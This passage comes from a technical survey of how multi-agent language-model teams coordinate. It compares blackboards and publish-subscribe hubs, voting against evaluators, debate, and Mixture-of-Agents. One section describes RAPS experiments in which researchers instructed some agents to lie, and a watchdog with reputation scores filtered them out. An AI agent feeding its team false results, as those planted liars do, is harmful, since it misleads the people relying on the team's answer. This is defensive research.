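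1. An entry agent, such as an analyst, receives the question and publishes a message, which may include a plan for the next step.
2. Its broker compares the message with the other agents' role descriptions. A small model turns each text into numbers that represent its meaning, and the broker picks up to three agents with a similarity above 0.5.
3. The broker drops any agent with a bad reputation.
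4. The remaining agents rewrite their own role descriptions to fit the message, do their part of the work and publish the results.
5. Their brokers repeat the matching until the agents signal that they have finished, or until five rounds have passed.
6. One agent receives all the published messages and writes the final answer.

In a GSM8K example given by Li and colleagues, John drives away from home for three hours at 60 mph and then turns around. He spends two hours in standstill traffic, half an hour at 30 mph and an hour and a half at 80 mph. The task is to find how far he is from home at that point. An analyst splits the trip into two parts, and a solver works out that John drove 180 miles on the way out. The solver's broker then passes the problem to two agents, one of which the researchers had instructed to lie. The liar gives the standstill traffic a speed of 5 mph, while the other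 agent correctly calculates that John drove 135 miles back. A watchdog, a model call that checks replies on the solver's behalf, rejects the liar's work. An inspector approves the other result, and the final agent subtracts 135 from 180 to get 45 miles.

RAPS agents build on one another's work, unlike the responders in a simple broadcast. The final agent, an aggregator, writes a synthesis.

Li and colleagues compared RAPS with other methods on MMLU, three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, SVAMP and AQuA) and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. All the methods used the same commercial model, and each team had five agents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for RAPS and some of the other methods.

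| Method | Average | MMLU | GSM8K | SVAMP | AQuA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPS | 90.0 | 88.2 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 82.6 | 91.5 |
| G-Designer, which trains a network to design the topology | 88.0 | 86.3 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 79.4 | 90.2 |
| AFlow, which searches for a workflow in advance | 87.8 | 85.6 | 94.1 | 90.0 | 78.5 | 91.0 |
| A team that debates | 85.4 | 85.0 | 92.4 | 89.8 | 77.3 | 82.6 |
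| One model, several answers and a vote | 83.6 | 82.4 | 92.4 | 88.9 | 76.8 | 77.5 |
| One model, reasoning step by step | 82.8 | 83.0 | 92.1 | 88.4 | 74.7 | 75.7 |

RAPS came first on all five benchmarks, but some of the margins are tiny. It led by three questions out of 153 on MMLU and by less than one problem out of 164 on HumanEval. The larger sets give somewhat better evidence, with leads of about 17 questions out of 1,319 on GSM8K and 15 out of 1,000 on SVAMP. Winning all five also makes it less likely that the overall result was luck.

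None of the 14 rival teams used a blackboard, so the experiment can't show whether a hub beats a blackboard. The closest match to a simple hub is a single model that gives several answers and takes a vote. It scored 6.4 points lower than RAPS on average, but the comparison didn't control for the amount of computation.

Much of RAPS's advantage came from role rewriting and reputations, two features it adds to publish-subscribe. Without them, it scored 83.7 on MMLU, one question better than a single model reasoning step by step. Restoring role rewriting alone raised the score to 86.9, and restoring reputations alone raised it to 85.6. Without either feature, RAPS scored 92.8 on GSM8K, against 92.1 for the single model. It kept a large lead over the single model on HumanEval, at 88.5 against 75.7, but GPTSwarm, a team with a topology chosen in advance, also scored 88.5.

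Better matching also helped a little. When Li and colleagues used a language model as the broker in the full system, scores rose to 89.5 on MMLU, 95.9 on GSM8K and 93.7 on HumanEval, but communication became slower. *Neural Router* (2026) explores the same idea for a single general-purpose broker.

### How RAPS handles liars

The watchdog gives a message a mark $s$ of 1 if it is bad and 0 if it is useful. For each agent it deals with, the software keeps two counts, $x$ for bad marks and $y$ for good ones. Both start at 1 and change after each mark:

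$$x \leftarrow 0.9x + s, \qquad y \leftarrow 0.9y + (1-s)$$

The reputation score is $x/(x+y)$, so a high score is bad. Brokers send messages only to agents with scores below 0.7. A new agent starts at 0.5. One bad mark raises its score to 0.68, and a second raises it to 0.77, which excludes it. Agents can also share their counts, but reports based on one bad mark each can't push a score past 0.7. At least one agent therefore has to catch a liar twice before any broker excludes the liar.

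Li and colleagues tested this defence on MMLU by instructing some of the agents to lie:

| Liars in the team | RAPS | RAPS without reputations | A team that debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 88.2 | 86.9 | 85.0 |
| 1 of 5 | 87.6 | 83.7 | 78.4 |
| 2 of 5 | 84.3 | 69.3 | 62.1 |
| 3 of 5 | 83.0 | 33.3 | 30.7 |
| 5 of 10 | 86.3 | 53.6 | 47.7 |

When three of five agents lied, RAPS lost only about five points, which is surprisingly little for a system that needs two bad marks to exclude an agent. The published algorithm resets the counts for each question, and a question lasts at most five rounds. Li and colleagues list this slow start as a weakness and suggest carrying reputations over between sessions. In the example about John's drive, however, the liar's result never reached the final agent, even though the watchdog had caught the liar only once. Perhaps immediate checking helped more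 than accumulated reputation.

Lies on MMLU are also fairly easy to catch. The model answers 81.7 percent of the questions correctly on its own, so a watchdog using the same model can often recognise a wrong answer. This would be harder in the supplier example, where the watchdog would have to read a contract to check a claim about it.

### The supplier question through a hub

Suppose a controller publishes the question about suppliers A and B with a two-minute limit. The press agent answers first and recommends B because of the complaint about A. The records agent also recommends B and reports 18 late deliveries for A and 9 for B. The contracts agent has the longest documents and is still reading.

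An aggregator that takes a vote can stop here, because a third answer can't change the result. The quorum rule works as intended, but the team chooses B without seeing the sample-approval clause, which excuses most of A's late deliveries.

An aggregator that writes a synthesis should wait for late answers. Suppose the contracts agent answers just before the limit, recommends A on price, and includes the clause in a list of unusual terms. The aggregator is then the first to receive both the clause and the count of late deliveries. Neither answer connects the two, so the aggregator has to. In one pass and without the delivery dates, it can only warn that the figure of 18 may be too high.

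A lead agent like the one in BMW Agents could send a second broadcast, giving all three responders the clause and asking whether it changes their findings. The records agent would correct its count, and the lead could then recommend A. The other two agents would probably have nothing to add, but their replies would still cost money.

This version depends on the lead seeing that the clause matters. The lead could instead send all three first answers to every responder and ask for new ones, which would give the records agent a chance to make the connection. The responders would no longer be independent in the second round, and they would see much the same information as agents on a board.

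With RAPS, the result could depend on how the developer worded the agents' roles. The broker would send the records agent's message about late deliveries to the contracts agent only if the message was similar enough to that agent's role description. "Checks delivery terms and deadlines" would probably match, but "Compares prices in supplier contracts" might not, and the clause could then go unread.

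## Which design do AutoGen, CAMEL, ChatDev and MemGPT use?

Of these four systems, only AutoGen comes close to either design, and developers can use it to build both. CAMEL and ChatDev consist of conversations between two agents, without a blackboard or hub. MemGPT manages the memory of a single agent. A fifth system, MetaGPT, belongs in the comparison because its agents share a store and also subscribe to what goes into it.

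All five date from 2023. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 3*, counts all but MemGPT among the 2023 papers that people actually cite. Their test scores are out of date because they come from GPT-4 and older models, but their ways of coordinating agents are still worth classifying by the four choices from the first section: what an agent sees, what activates it, whether agents act in turn or in parallel, and how the team reaches an answer.

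### AutoGen: first a group chat, then a hub

AutoGen is an open-source framework that began at Microsoft Research. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) built it around agents that can receive a message and reply to it. An agent can be a language model, a program that runs code, or a person. In the simplest arrangement, an assistant writes code and a second agent runs it and sends back the output. Each agent replies automatically to whatever it receives, so the exchange needs no separate controller. The agents continue until they reach a stopping condition, such as a message containing an agreed keyword.

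Larger teams can use a group chat, in which a manager repeatedly selects a speaker, collects its message and broadcasts it to the other agents. In the supplier example, the records agent might speak first and report 18 late deliveries for A against 9 for B. The contracts agent receives this report and, when selected, mentions the clause about sample approvals. The records agent now has the clause, but it can recount the late deliveries only if the manager selects it again.

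As in a blackboard team, every agent sees every message and a central manager decides who acts next. The manager normally chooses by prompting a language model, although Meiklejohn notes that developers can give it fixed rules about who may follow whom.

Unlike a blackboard, AutoGen has no shared entries for agents to correct. As in AgentScope's message hub, each agent builds its own record from the messages it sends and receives, so the wrong count stays in every agent's record beside the corrected one. The group chat also has no built-in evaluator or aggregator, so a developer who wants a vote or a final judge has to add one.

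In AutoGen's best-known result, Wu and colleagues found that its two-agent arrangement beat GPT-4 alone, and ChatGPT with a code interpreter, on 120 hard mathematics problems. They tested the group chat only in a pilot study of 12 tasks, which compared two prompts for the manager. The group chat solved more tasks, with fewer model calls, when the prompt treated speaker selection as a role-play than when it was based only on the task. This suggests that how a manager picks speakers can matter, though the sample was small. The study didn't compare the group chat with a hub.

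AutoGen can also support an orchestrator. In one application, a commander agent sends a user's question to a writer agent, has a safeguard agent check the writer's code, and runs the code only if the safeguard clears it. All messages go through the commander, so the agents neither share a blackboard nor broadcast to each other.

Microsoft later gave AutoGen an event-driven core, which is a publish-subscribe hub. Microsoft's *Topic and Subscription* explains that the core delivers messages by topic. Each topic has a type, which marks the kind of message, and a source, which identifies the particular case. If a developer subscribes a coder and a reviewer to the type "coding", and a triage agent to the type "triage", a "coding" message reaches the coder and the reviewer but not the triage agent.

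A topic's source keeps messages about different cases separate. For example, every bug report on GitHub has its own address. If that address is the topic's source, the software creates a separate triage agent for each report, and the agent working on report 9 doesn't receive messages about report 1. A message on a topic without subscribers reaches nobody, so a finding could be lost if the topic name is mistyped.

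An agent can also send a message directly to one named agent. According to Microsoft's *Message and Communication*, agents in the core can communicate only through messages. A developer who wants a board therefore has to build it, perhaps as an agent that stores entries and sends them out on request. Rebuilding the group chat takes less work. All the agents subscribe to one topic, and a manager sends a direct message to whichever agent should speak next. The hub delivers messages, while the manager acts as a blackboard's control unit.

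By 2026 AutoGen had a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, which merges it with Semantic Kernel, another of the company's toolkits. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 in April and urged AutoGen users to migrate. The new framework offers five ready-made patterns:

- Sequential: agents work one after another.
- Concurrent: agents work in parallel, as in the broadcast hub of the previous section.
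- Handoff: one agent passes the task to another.
- Group chat: the pattern inherited from AutoGen.
- Magentic-One: an orchestrator plans the work and assigns it.

Developers can also define their own graph of steps, with branches that run in parallel and join again, so readers can infer little about how a team coordinates from the framework's name. When researchers report that their system beat "AutoGen", readers need to check which AutoGen arrangement they tested before drawing any conclusion about boards or hubs.

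### MetaGPT: a shared pool with subscriptions

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) models its team on a software company. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, and a project manager divides up the work. An engineer then writes the code and a quality-assurance agent tests it. The agents exchange documents in fixed formats rather than chatting, because Hong and colleagues worried that free conversation would distort information passed between agents.

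Agents put every document in a shared message pool, where any agent can retrieve it, as on a blackboard. Each role also subscribes to the documents it needs, as in a publish-subscribe hub. For instance, the architect subscribes to the product manager's requirements and can ignore the test reports. An agent starts work once it has received all the documents it depends on.

MetaGPT lacks the control component that Corkill's definition of a blackboard requires, which would choose which agent should act based on the current state of the work. Instead, the dependencies between documents settle most of the order before the team begins. Yan and colleagues nevertheless call MetaGPT a typical example of a blackboard.

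Han and Zhang also distinguish their LbMAS from MetaGPT on two grounds, though the control unit is a clearer difference than either. First, they describe MetaGPT's pool as an aid for storing knowledge, whereas LbMAS agents communicate only through the board. That description is hard to reconcile with Hong and colleagues' account, in which the pool is meant to replace one-to-one messages. Second, they say LbMAS agents decide for themselves what to write. This distinction is better supported, since each MetaGPT role has to produce a set type of document.

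The table in Yan and colleagues' survey also lists MetaGPT among the teams that use a summariser and whose agents speak simultaneously. That timing label looks wrong, because Hong and colleagues describe MetaGPT's agents as working in sequence.

Meiklejohn criticises the pool because it only grows and keeps no record of which messages an agent had read when it wrote its own. If two agents edited the same file, the framework would not stop one from overwriting the other's work. A strict sequence of roles makes such a clash unlikely, but a developer who let several engineer agents work in parallel would have to deal with it.

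MetaGPT has no evaluator or aggregator, because its agents build one product in stages instead of proposing rival answers. But its engineer agent runs tests and can revise failing code up to three times. With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9 percent of the problems in HumanEval and 87.7 percent of those in MBPP, both sets of programming problems, on its first submission.

### CAMEL and ChatDev: conversations between two agents

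In CAMEL, one agent plays a user who gives instructions and the other plays an assistant who carries them out. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a stock trader and a Python programmer who build a trading program together. A third agent first turns a person's rough idea into a specific task. The trader then asks for one step at a time, starting with installing the necessary software, and the programmer answers each request before asking for the next.

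With only two agents, a board and a hub work in almost the same way. Both agents see every message, and each message activates the recipient, so no component has to decide who should see what or who should act next.

CAMEL's conversations still went wrong. Sometimes the assistant began giving orders, repeated its instructions back, or promised to do something and didn't. Some pairs got stuck thanking each other or saying goodbye. Meiklejohn objects that CAMEL relies on prompts to prevent these failures and has no structural enforcement. That is slightly too harsh. The software couldn't repair a failing conversation, but it did end a conversation if the assistant gave an instruction, if the user gave none for three rounds, or after 40 messages.

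CAMEL also has an optional critic, either a model or a person, that can choose among proposals or comment on them. The critic is an evaluator in this report's terms, so a CAMEL team can have an evaluator without a blackboard.

People preferred CAMEL's solutions to single answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo in 76.3 percent of 453 votes, and preferred the single answers in 10.4 percent. CAMEL's two agents also ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4, a stronger model, condensed their conversation into the solution that voters read. The single answers had no such editing, so the comparison favored CAMEL, and some of the preference may be for GPT-4's writing.

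*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) links many such conversations into a chain. It divides software development into design, coding and testing, and divides the last two into smaller tasks. In each task, an instructor and an assistant talk until they agree on a result. The assistant can question the instructor before answering, for example to get the exact name of a software library. Qian and colleagues added this step to reduce code that was incomplete or wouldn't run.

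Within a phase, agents have access to the whole conversation, but only the results pass to the next phase. This keeps inputs short, but a later agent can't recover details that the results leave out. In the supplier example, suppose the first conversation is about price and its result is "A is slightly cheaper". The contracts agent may have mentioned the sample-approval clause in that conversation. If the result omits the clause, it won't prompt the records agent to report the late deliveries in the next conversation.

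ChatDev's agents talk in pairs, and the sequence of tasks determines who acts. The design is neither a blackboard nor a publish-subscribe hub, since the agents have no subscriptions and no store that all of them can read. A conversation ends after ten rounds, or after two rounds in a row without changes, and the last conversation produces the finished program. Meiklejohn points out that the system has no fallback if a pair still disagrees when its conversation ends.

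ChatDev and MetaGPT each scored higher in tests run by their own developers. Hong and colleagues, who developed MetaGPT, had people rate programs for seven tasks on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 meant flawless. MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. Qian and colleagues, who developed ChatDev, used 1,200 tasks and measured whether programs were complete, ran, and matched the request. ChatDev's overall score, the product of these three measures, was 0.395, against 0.152 for MetaGPT. Most of the gap came from the share of programs that ran, which was 88 percent for ChatDev and 41 percent for MetaGPT.

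Qian and colleagues' sample was much larger, but the contradiction is a good reason not to rely on either result. Even if one system clearly did better, that would not show whether a shared pool works better than a chain of conversations, because the two systems also differ in their roles, prompts, document formats and methods of testing code.

### MemGPT: storage for one agent

Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, dealt with a problem that any long-running agent has, which is that its context window fills up. They borrowed a solution from computer operating systems, which move data between fast memory and a disk as programs need it. In MemGPT the context window plays the part of the fast memory, and databases outside it play the part of the disk. The process goes like this:

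1. The software adds each new message to the context window and saves a copy in a database.
2. When the window is about 70 percent full, the software warns the model. The model can then save important facts, either in a small block of text that stays in the window or in outside storage.
3. When the window is full, the software removes a batch of older messages and puts a summary in their place.
4. If the model later needs a removed message, it can search the database and bring the message back.

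MemGPT raised GPT-4's score from 32.1 to 92.5 percent on questions about earlier conversations. GPT-4 alone had only a summary of those conversations, while MemGPT could search the full text. The full text was five sessions of about a dozen messages each, or about 3,000 tokens at the average of 50 per message that Packer and colleagues assume elsewhere, so it would have fitted in GPT-4's window of 8,192. The result therefore shows that searching a full record beats reading a lossy summary, but not that MemGPT beats giving the model the whole record.

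Like a blackboard, MemGPT's storage keeps information until it becomes useful. But LbMAS pastes the whole board into each agent's input, whereas a MemGPT agent must search for what it needs. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), the main weakness of MemGPT's approach is choosing what to move in and out of the context window. Bringing in the wrong text wastes tokens, while archiving too much can cause "memory blindness", in which an agent has no indication that an important fact is in storage. A contracts agent that had archived the sample-approval clause could then miss it. A team whose board outgrew its agents' context windows would face the same problem.

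MemGPT later became a platform called Letta, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). MemGPT has a single agent, so the four choices about teams barely apply to it, and that agent could work equally well as a responder in a hub or a member of a blackboard team. Its memory becomes a shared store only if a developer lets several agents read and edit the same block of text. A full blackboard would also need a control unit.

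The table classifies the systems as their 2023 papers describe them, along with AutoGen's later core.

| System | What an agent sees | What activates it | Timing | Final answer | Closest design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen group chat | Every message | The manager's choice | In turn | No built-in method | Blackboard, but with no shared entries to edit |
| AutoGen's event-driven core | Messages on its topics, and direct messages | An incoming message | In turn or in parallel | No built-in method | Hub |
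| MetaGPT | Documents its role subscribes to, and any others it retrieves | The arrival of every document it needs | In turn | The tested program at the end of the sequence | Both, but with no control unit |
| CAMEL | The whole conversation | The other agent's message | In turn | The solution built up in conversation, with an optional critic as evaluator | Neither |
| ChatDev | Its current phase, and results from earlier ones | A fixed sequence of tasks | In turn | The program from the last conversation | Neither |
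| MemGPT | Its context window, and whatever it retrieves | A message, a warning or a timer | Only one agent | The agent's own reply | Neither |

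## Is it better to choose one proposal or to merge them?

The better choice depends mostly on how often each proposal is correct and how well the team can recognise a correct one. If most proposals are correct and software can tell which answers match, few methods do better than a vote. If most are wrong, a vote can do worse than a single agent, and the team needs an evaluator that can identify a correct proposal. Merging proposals into a new written answer can produce a correct answer that no agent proposed, but it can also introduce errors into correct ones.

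### Five agents and a two-way question

Suppose $n$ agents each answer a question that has two possible answers, without seeing one another's work. Each agent is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. With an odd number of agents, a majority vote is right when more than half of them are:

$$P_{\text{vote}} = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ agents are right. With five agents and $p = 0.6$, the terms for three, four and five right answers are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote is right about 68 percent of the time.

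An evaluator needs only one right proposal, but it has to pick it. All $n$ proposals are wrong with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $s$ is the chance that the evaluator picks a right proposal when at least one exists, then

$$P_{\text{evaluator}} = s\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)$$

With $p = 0.6$, at least one of the five proposals is right 99 percent of the time, so the evaluator is as accurate as the vote if $s$ is about 0.69. The table gives the same calculation for other values of $p$. Its last column shows $s$ for an evaluator that picks at random and is therefore right with probability $p$ overall.

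| Chance that each agent is right | Vote is right | A right proposal exists | $s$ needed to match the vote | $s$ of a blind pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16% | 83% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 97% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 68% | 99% | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 94% | almost 100% | 0.94 | 0.80 |

At $p = 0.3$ the evaluator needs an $s$ of only 0.20 to match the vote. This threshold is low because the vote does so badly, so it isn't evidence in favor of evaluators. Picking a proposal at random already gives an $s$ of 0.36, which means the team would do better to ask one agent and ignore the rest than to vote. Agents can be wrong this often on a two-way question when the evidence they have points the wrong way. In the supplier example, two of the three agents recommended B because neither had the clause about sample approvals.

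At $p = 0.8$ the evaluator can make almost no mistakes before it does worse than the vote. It could still match the vote by always picking a proposal that most agents agree with, so it does worse only if it overrules the majority and is wrong too often in those cases.

### More than two possible answers

Many questions have more than two possible answers. If the task is to work out how far John is from home, agents that make different mistakes get different numbers, so the most common answer can win with only two votes.

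If five agents again have $p = 0.3$, but no two wrong answers ever match, two right answers are enough to win the vote. The team gets at least two right answers 47 percent of the time. If only one agent is right, all five answers differ and the team picks one at random, which adds 7 percentage points. The vote is now right 54 percent of the time instead of 16, and an evaluator needs an $s$ of 0.65 instead of 0.20 to match it.

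Wrong answers do match in practice, because some mistakes are common. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, worked out when a vote succeeds anyway. The right answer has to be the likeliest single answer, but its probability can be well below one half. Let $K$ be the number of possible answers and $\Delta$ the gap in probability between the right answer and the likeliest wrong one. If $N$, the number of agents, is larger than $K/\Delta^2$, then

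$$P(\text{vote is right}) \ge 1 - e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\,-\,1\right)^2}$$

Suppose there are four options, and each agent picks the right one with probability 0.4 and each wrong one with probability 0.2. The guarantee applies only above 100 agents and reaches 99 percent at about 1,000. For a team of five, direct calculation gives the vote a 51 percent chance of being right, a modest but useful gain over a single agent's 40 percent. If agents are more likely to pick a particular wrong answer than the right one, adding agents makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

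Written answers are harder to vote on because no two recommendations or research plans are worded identically. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) handles this by prompting each agent with a numbered list of complete solutions and asking for the number of the best one. The agents are still voting, but they now have to evaluate whole solutions, so the result depends on how well they judge solutions as well as how well they write them.

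### Agents that make the same mistakes

All of these calculations assume that the agents' errors are independent. Agents that run the same model on the same text will often fail on the same questions. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two agents being right, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. The average of $n$ independent scores has variance $\sigma^2/n$. With correlation $r$ between each pair, the variance is $(\sigma^2/n)(1+(n-1)r)$. The number of independent agents that would give the same variance is therefore

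$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Five agents with $r = 0.5$ count as 1.7 independent agents. A hundred count as 1.98, and the number stays below 2 however large the team is.

The effective number describes the variance of an average, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a vote, which depends on how the errors overlap. Suppose the five agents all give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the other half, which makes $r = 0.5$. If each agent is right with probability $p = 0.6$ on a two-way question, this correlation lowers the vote's accuracy only from 68 to 64 percent, but it lowers the chance that at least one proposal is right from 99 to 79 percent. Correlation can therefore hurt an evaluator more than a vote, because an evaluator relies on at least one agent being right when the others are wrong.

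In the supplier example, the records agent and the press agent are both wrong because neither has the contract. Another agent with more press reports would probably add a third vote for B.

Developers can try to lower $r$ by using different models, prompts or documents, but this may bring in weaker agents. If five fully independent agents are each right 60 percent of the time, their vote is right 68 percent of the time, which is slightly worse than one agent that is right 70 percent of the time.

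### Mixture-of-Agents: several models or one good one?

This trade-off is central to an argument about Mixture-of-Agents, one of the best-known merging systems. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged models in layers. The models in the first layer answer the question separately. Each model in the next layer receives the question and all of those answers, then writes its own. This works like a hub that rebroadcasts the task with the previous round's answers attached. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the layers as fully connected and adds a trained router that selects agents to suit the context.

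A team of open models built by Wang and colleagues scored 65.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, ahead of GPT-4 Omni's 57.5. On this benchmark, a judge based on GPT-4 compares each response with a reference answer written by GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for length. The score therefore measures how often the judge picks a response, and the response it picks may not be the correct one.

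In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the gain came from having different models. They rebuilt a two-layer version with six models, which scored between 25.4 and 53.1 on their own, with an average of about 37. The merged answer scored 59.1. When the same aggregator was given six answers from the strongest model, WizardLM, the score rose to 65.7.

Wang and colleagues had also tried a single proposer but got a different result. Li and colleagues suspect that the earlier test used a weaker model as the proposer, since the original paper doesn't name the model.

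Li and colleagues ran a second experiment on three tests with right answers: MMLU (general knowledge), CRUX (working out what short programs do) and MATH (mathematics). They used three small models, each strong on a different test, and tried 13 mixtures of them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the best mixture chosen separately for each test.

| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
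|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for the test, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Answers from the best model, merged by the general-knowledge model | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Answers from the best model, merged by that same model | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

On CRUX and MATH, every mixture did worse than a single answer from the right specialist. Merging several answers from the specialist raised the score by only 0.2 points on MATH, where the model's short context window limited the team to three answers, and by about 3 points on the other two benchmarks. On MATH, a less suitable aggregator lowered the score below that of a single answer.

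This approach also requires knowing in advance which model is best at each kind of question. A mixture partly protects against not knowing this. When the researchers combined the three tests into one, two of the mixtures beat the repeated samples, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

In more than 200 experiments, Li and colleagues found that the merged answer improved with both the quality and variety of the proposals, and that quality mattered more. In Han and Zhang's blackboard experiments, the better team depended on the benchmark. Their all-Qwen team beat the mixed team on MATH, where Qwen was much stronger than Llama, but the mixed team won on GPQA.

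These comparisons test whose answers to merge. Every team merges, so the results can't show whether an evaluator or a vote would have done better with the same answers.

### Debate against a plain vote

*Debate or Vote* comes closer to a direct test. Choi and colleagues compare debate with a plain vote. In the debates, five agents answer separately, read other agents' answers, revise their own, and vote after the last round. The plain vote counts the agents' first answers. Any difference in results therefore comes from what the agents do after reading one another's answers.

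Agents that read proposals first tend to agree more, because each proposal becomes part of their input. Choi and colleagues model this with counts. Suppose an agent's belief is equivalent to having seen three votes for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability $3/5$. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds them to its counts. If $k$ of the five are right, its new probability is

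$$\frac{3+k}{10}$$

On average three of the five answers are right, which leaves the probability at 0.6. If only one is right, it drops to 0.4, and if all five are right, it rises to 0.8. Reading the answers changes each agent's belief but doesn't improve it on average. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected value after the next step equals its current value. Because all the agents read the same five answers, their beliefs move in the same direction, and their errors are more correlated by the next vote.

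The proof assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons behind them. An agent that checked the arithmetic would give right answers more weight than wrong ones, so its belief would improve on average. Choi and colleagues tried ways of giving correct answers more influence, and these improved debate. The model also doesn't account for agents sharing new facts. When the contracts agent posts its clause, the records agent can use it to redo a count, which is more useful than another vote for A.

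Choi and colleagues tested two small models on seven benchmarks, covering arithmetic, word problems, medicine, formal logic, everyday reasoning and judgements about which of two responses people prefer. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, all read all, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
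| Debate, all read all, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate, each reads only some others, two rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| A central agent merges the answers, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

The plain vote came first with both models, and debates of more than two rounds did worse than two-round debates. The vote also took much less computation, because five agents write only five answers for a vote but 15 for a two-round debate.

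With Qwen, the vote's higher average came entirely from arithmetic, where it scored 99 percent and the best debate scored 76. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2 and the debate 73.4. The debate was ahead on medicine, formal logic and common sense, by less than 3 points each time. With Llama, the vote beat the best debate by about 2 points even without arithmetic.

Qwen's arithmetic scores also fit the martingale theory poorly, since it predicts that debate will leave the agents about as accurate as before. A single agent got 81 percent right, but the debating team fell to 76 percent after two rounds and 67 percent after three, apparently because reading wrong sums made the agents less accurate.

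The central merging agent did worst, scoring below a single agent on average. With Qwen, it got only 43 percent of the arithmetic questions right after two rounds, while a vote on the agents' first answers would have got 99 percent. It beat the vote on medicine, by 81.6 to 79.4, but with Llama it lost to the vote on all seven benchmarks. Small models may be poor at merging, and a stronger aggregator could do better. But when the answers are numbers that software can match, there is little reason to have a model rewrite them.

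Choi and colleagues also ran a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, and the vote still accounted for most of the team's gain. A 2026 comparison by He and colleagues is consistent with this, since a re-implemented blackboard team never beat a vote with the same number of output tokens. In both studies every agent could read the whole question, so the agents had no private facts to exchange. These results are therefore a poor guide to teams like the one in the supplier example.

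### How reliable is a model as an evaluator?

The formula for the evaluator depends on $s$, which varies greatly between tasks. An evaluator that picks the lowest price rarely fails. ARIADNE's $s$ is high as long as its tests are good, but most evaluators can judge only from the text.

An evaluator that approves nearly every proposal has almost no basis for choosing among them. *SoundnessBench* (2026) contains 1,099 proposals for machine-learning research, and experts judged the soundness of a subset of them. With an ordinary prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B passed all the sound proposals in this subset but caught only 5.4 percent of the unsound ones. With a stricter prompt, it caught 55.6 percent of the unsound proposals but passed only 74.4 percent of the sound ones. If sound and unsound proposals were equally common, the stricter prompt would raise accuracy from about 53 to 65 percent, a large gain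 that still leaves about a third of the model's judgments wrong.

Choosing between two proposals is closer to what a team's evaluator does. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this with proposals for AI safety research:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote several proposals in response to each prompt.
2. Four researchers scored the proposals for a prompt separately, on a scale from 1 to 5.
3. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
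4. Baig and colleagues kept comparisons where a researcher felt strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points.

This left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60 percent of them. Other human researchers would agree an estimated 77 percent of the time. Random guessing would reach 60 percent or more about 4 percent of the time, and because Baig and colleagues tested several models, the chance that the best one would do so by luck is higher. The other models scored as low as about 41 percent.

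Suppose an evaluator takes five proposals in random order, compares two at a time and keeps the winner, and prefers a right proposal to a wrong one 60 percent of the time. If only one of the five is right, the evaluator ends up with it 29 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. An evaluator that prefers the right proposal 77 percent of the time would end up with it half the time. If the proposals instead come from five independent agents, each right with probability $p = 0.6$, the first evaluator would pick a right proposal 69 percent of the time, about the same as a majority vote, and the second would do so 82 percent of the time.

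That calculation assumes the evaluator's errors are independent from one comparison to the next. If it repeated the same misjudgement in every comparison on a two-way question, it would be right only 62 percent of the time at the weaker level. *TASTE* also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to good research.

Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different prompts. But a team's evaluator normally compares answers to the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on such pairs, models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the prompt.

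The human figure also needs a qualification. Researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before discussion. After discussion, they agreed on 68 percent of the judgements they felt strongly about, and on 77 percent once Baig and colleagues kept only large differences in score. The models had no discussion stage. In the comments on *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgements.

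The researchers' discussions are also evidence about the effects of reading other people's opinions. Baig and colleagues found that agreement between the two pairs also rose, although each had held its own discussion. This would not have happened if talking had only made partners conform to each other. Some of the original disagreements came from one person misreading a proposal, which a partner can correct but a vote cannot. However, part of the rise came from dropping the less confident judgements, on which agreement stayed near chance even after discussion.

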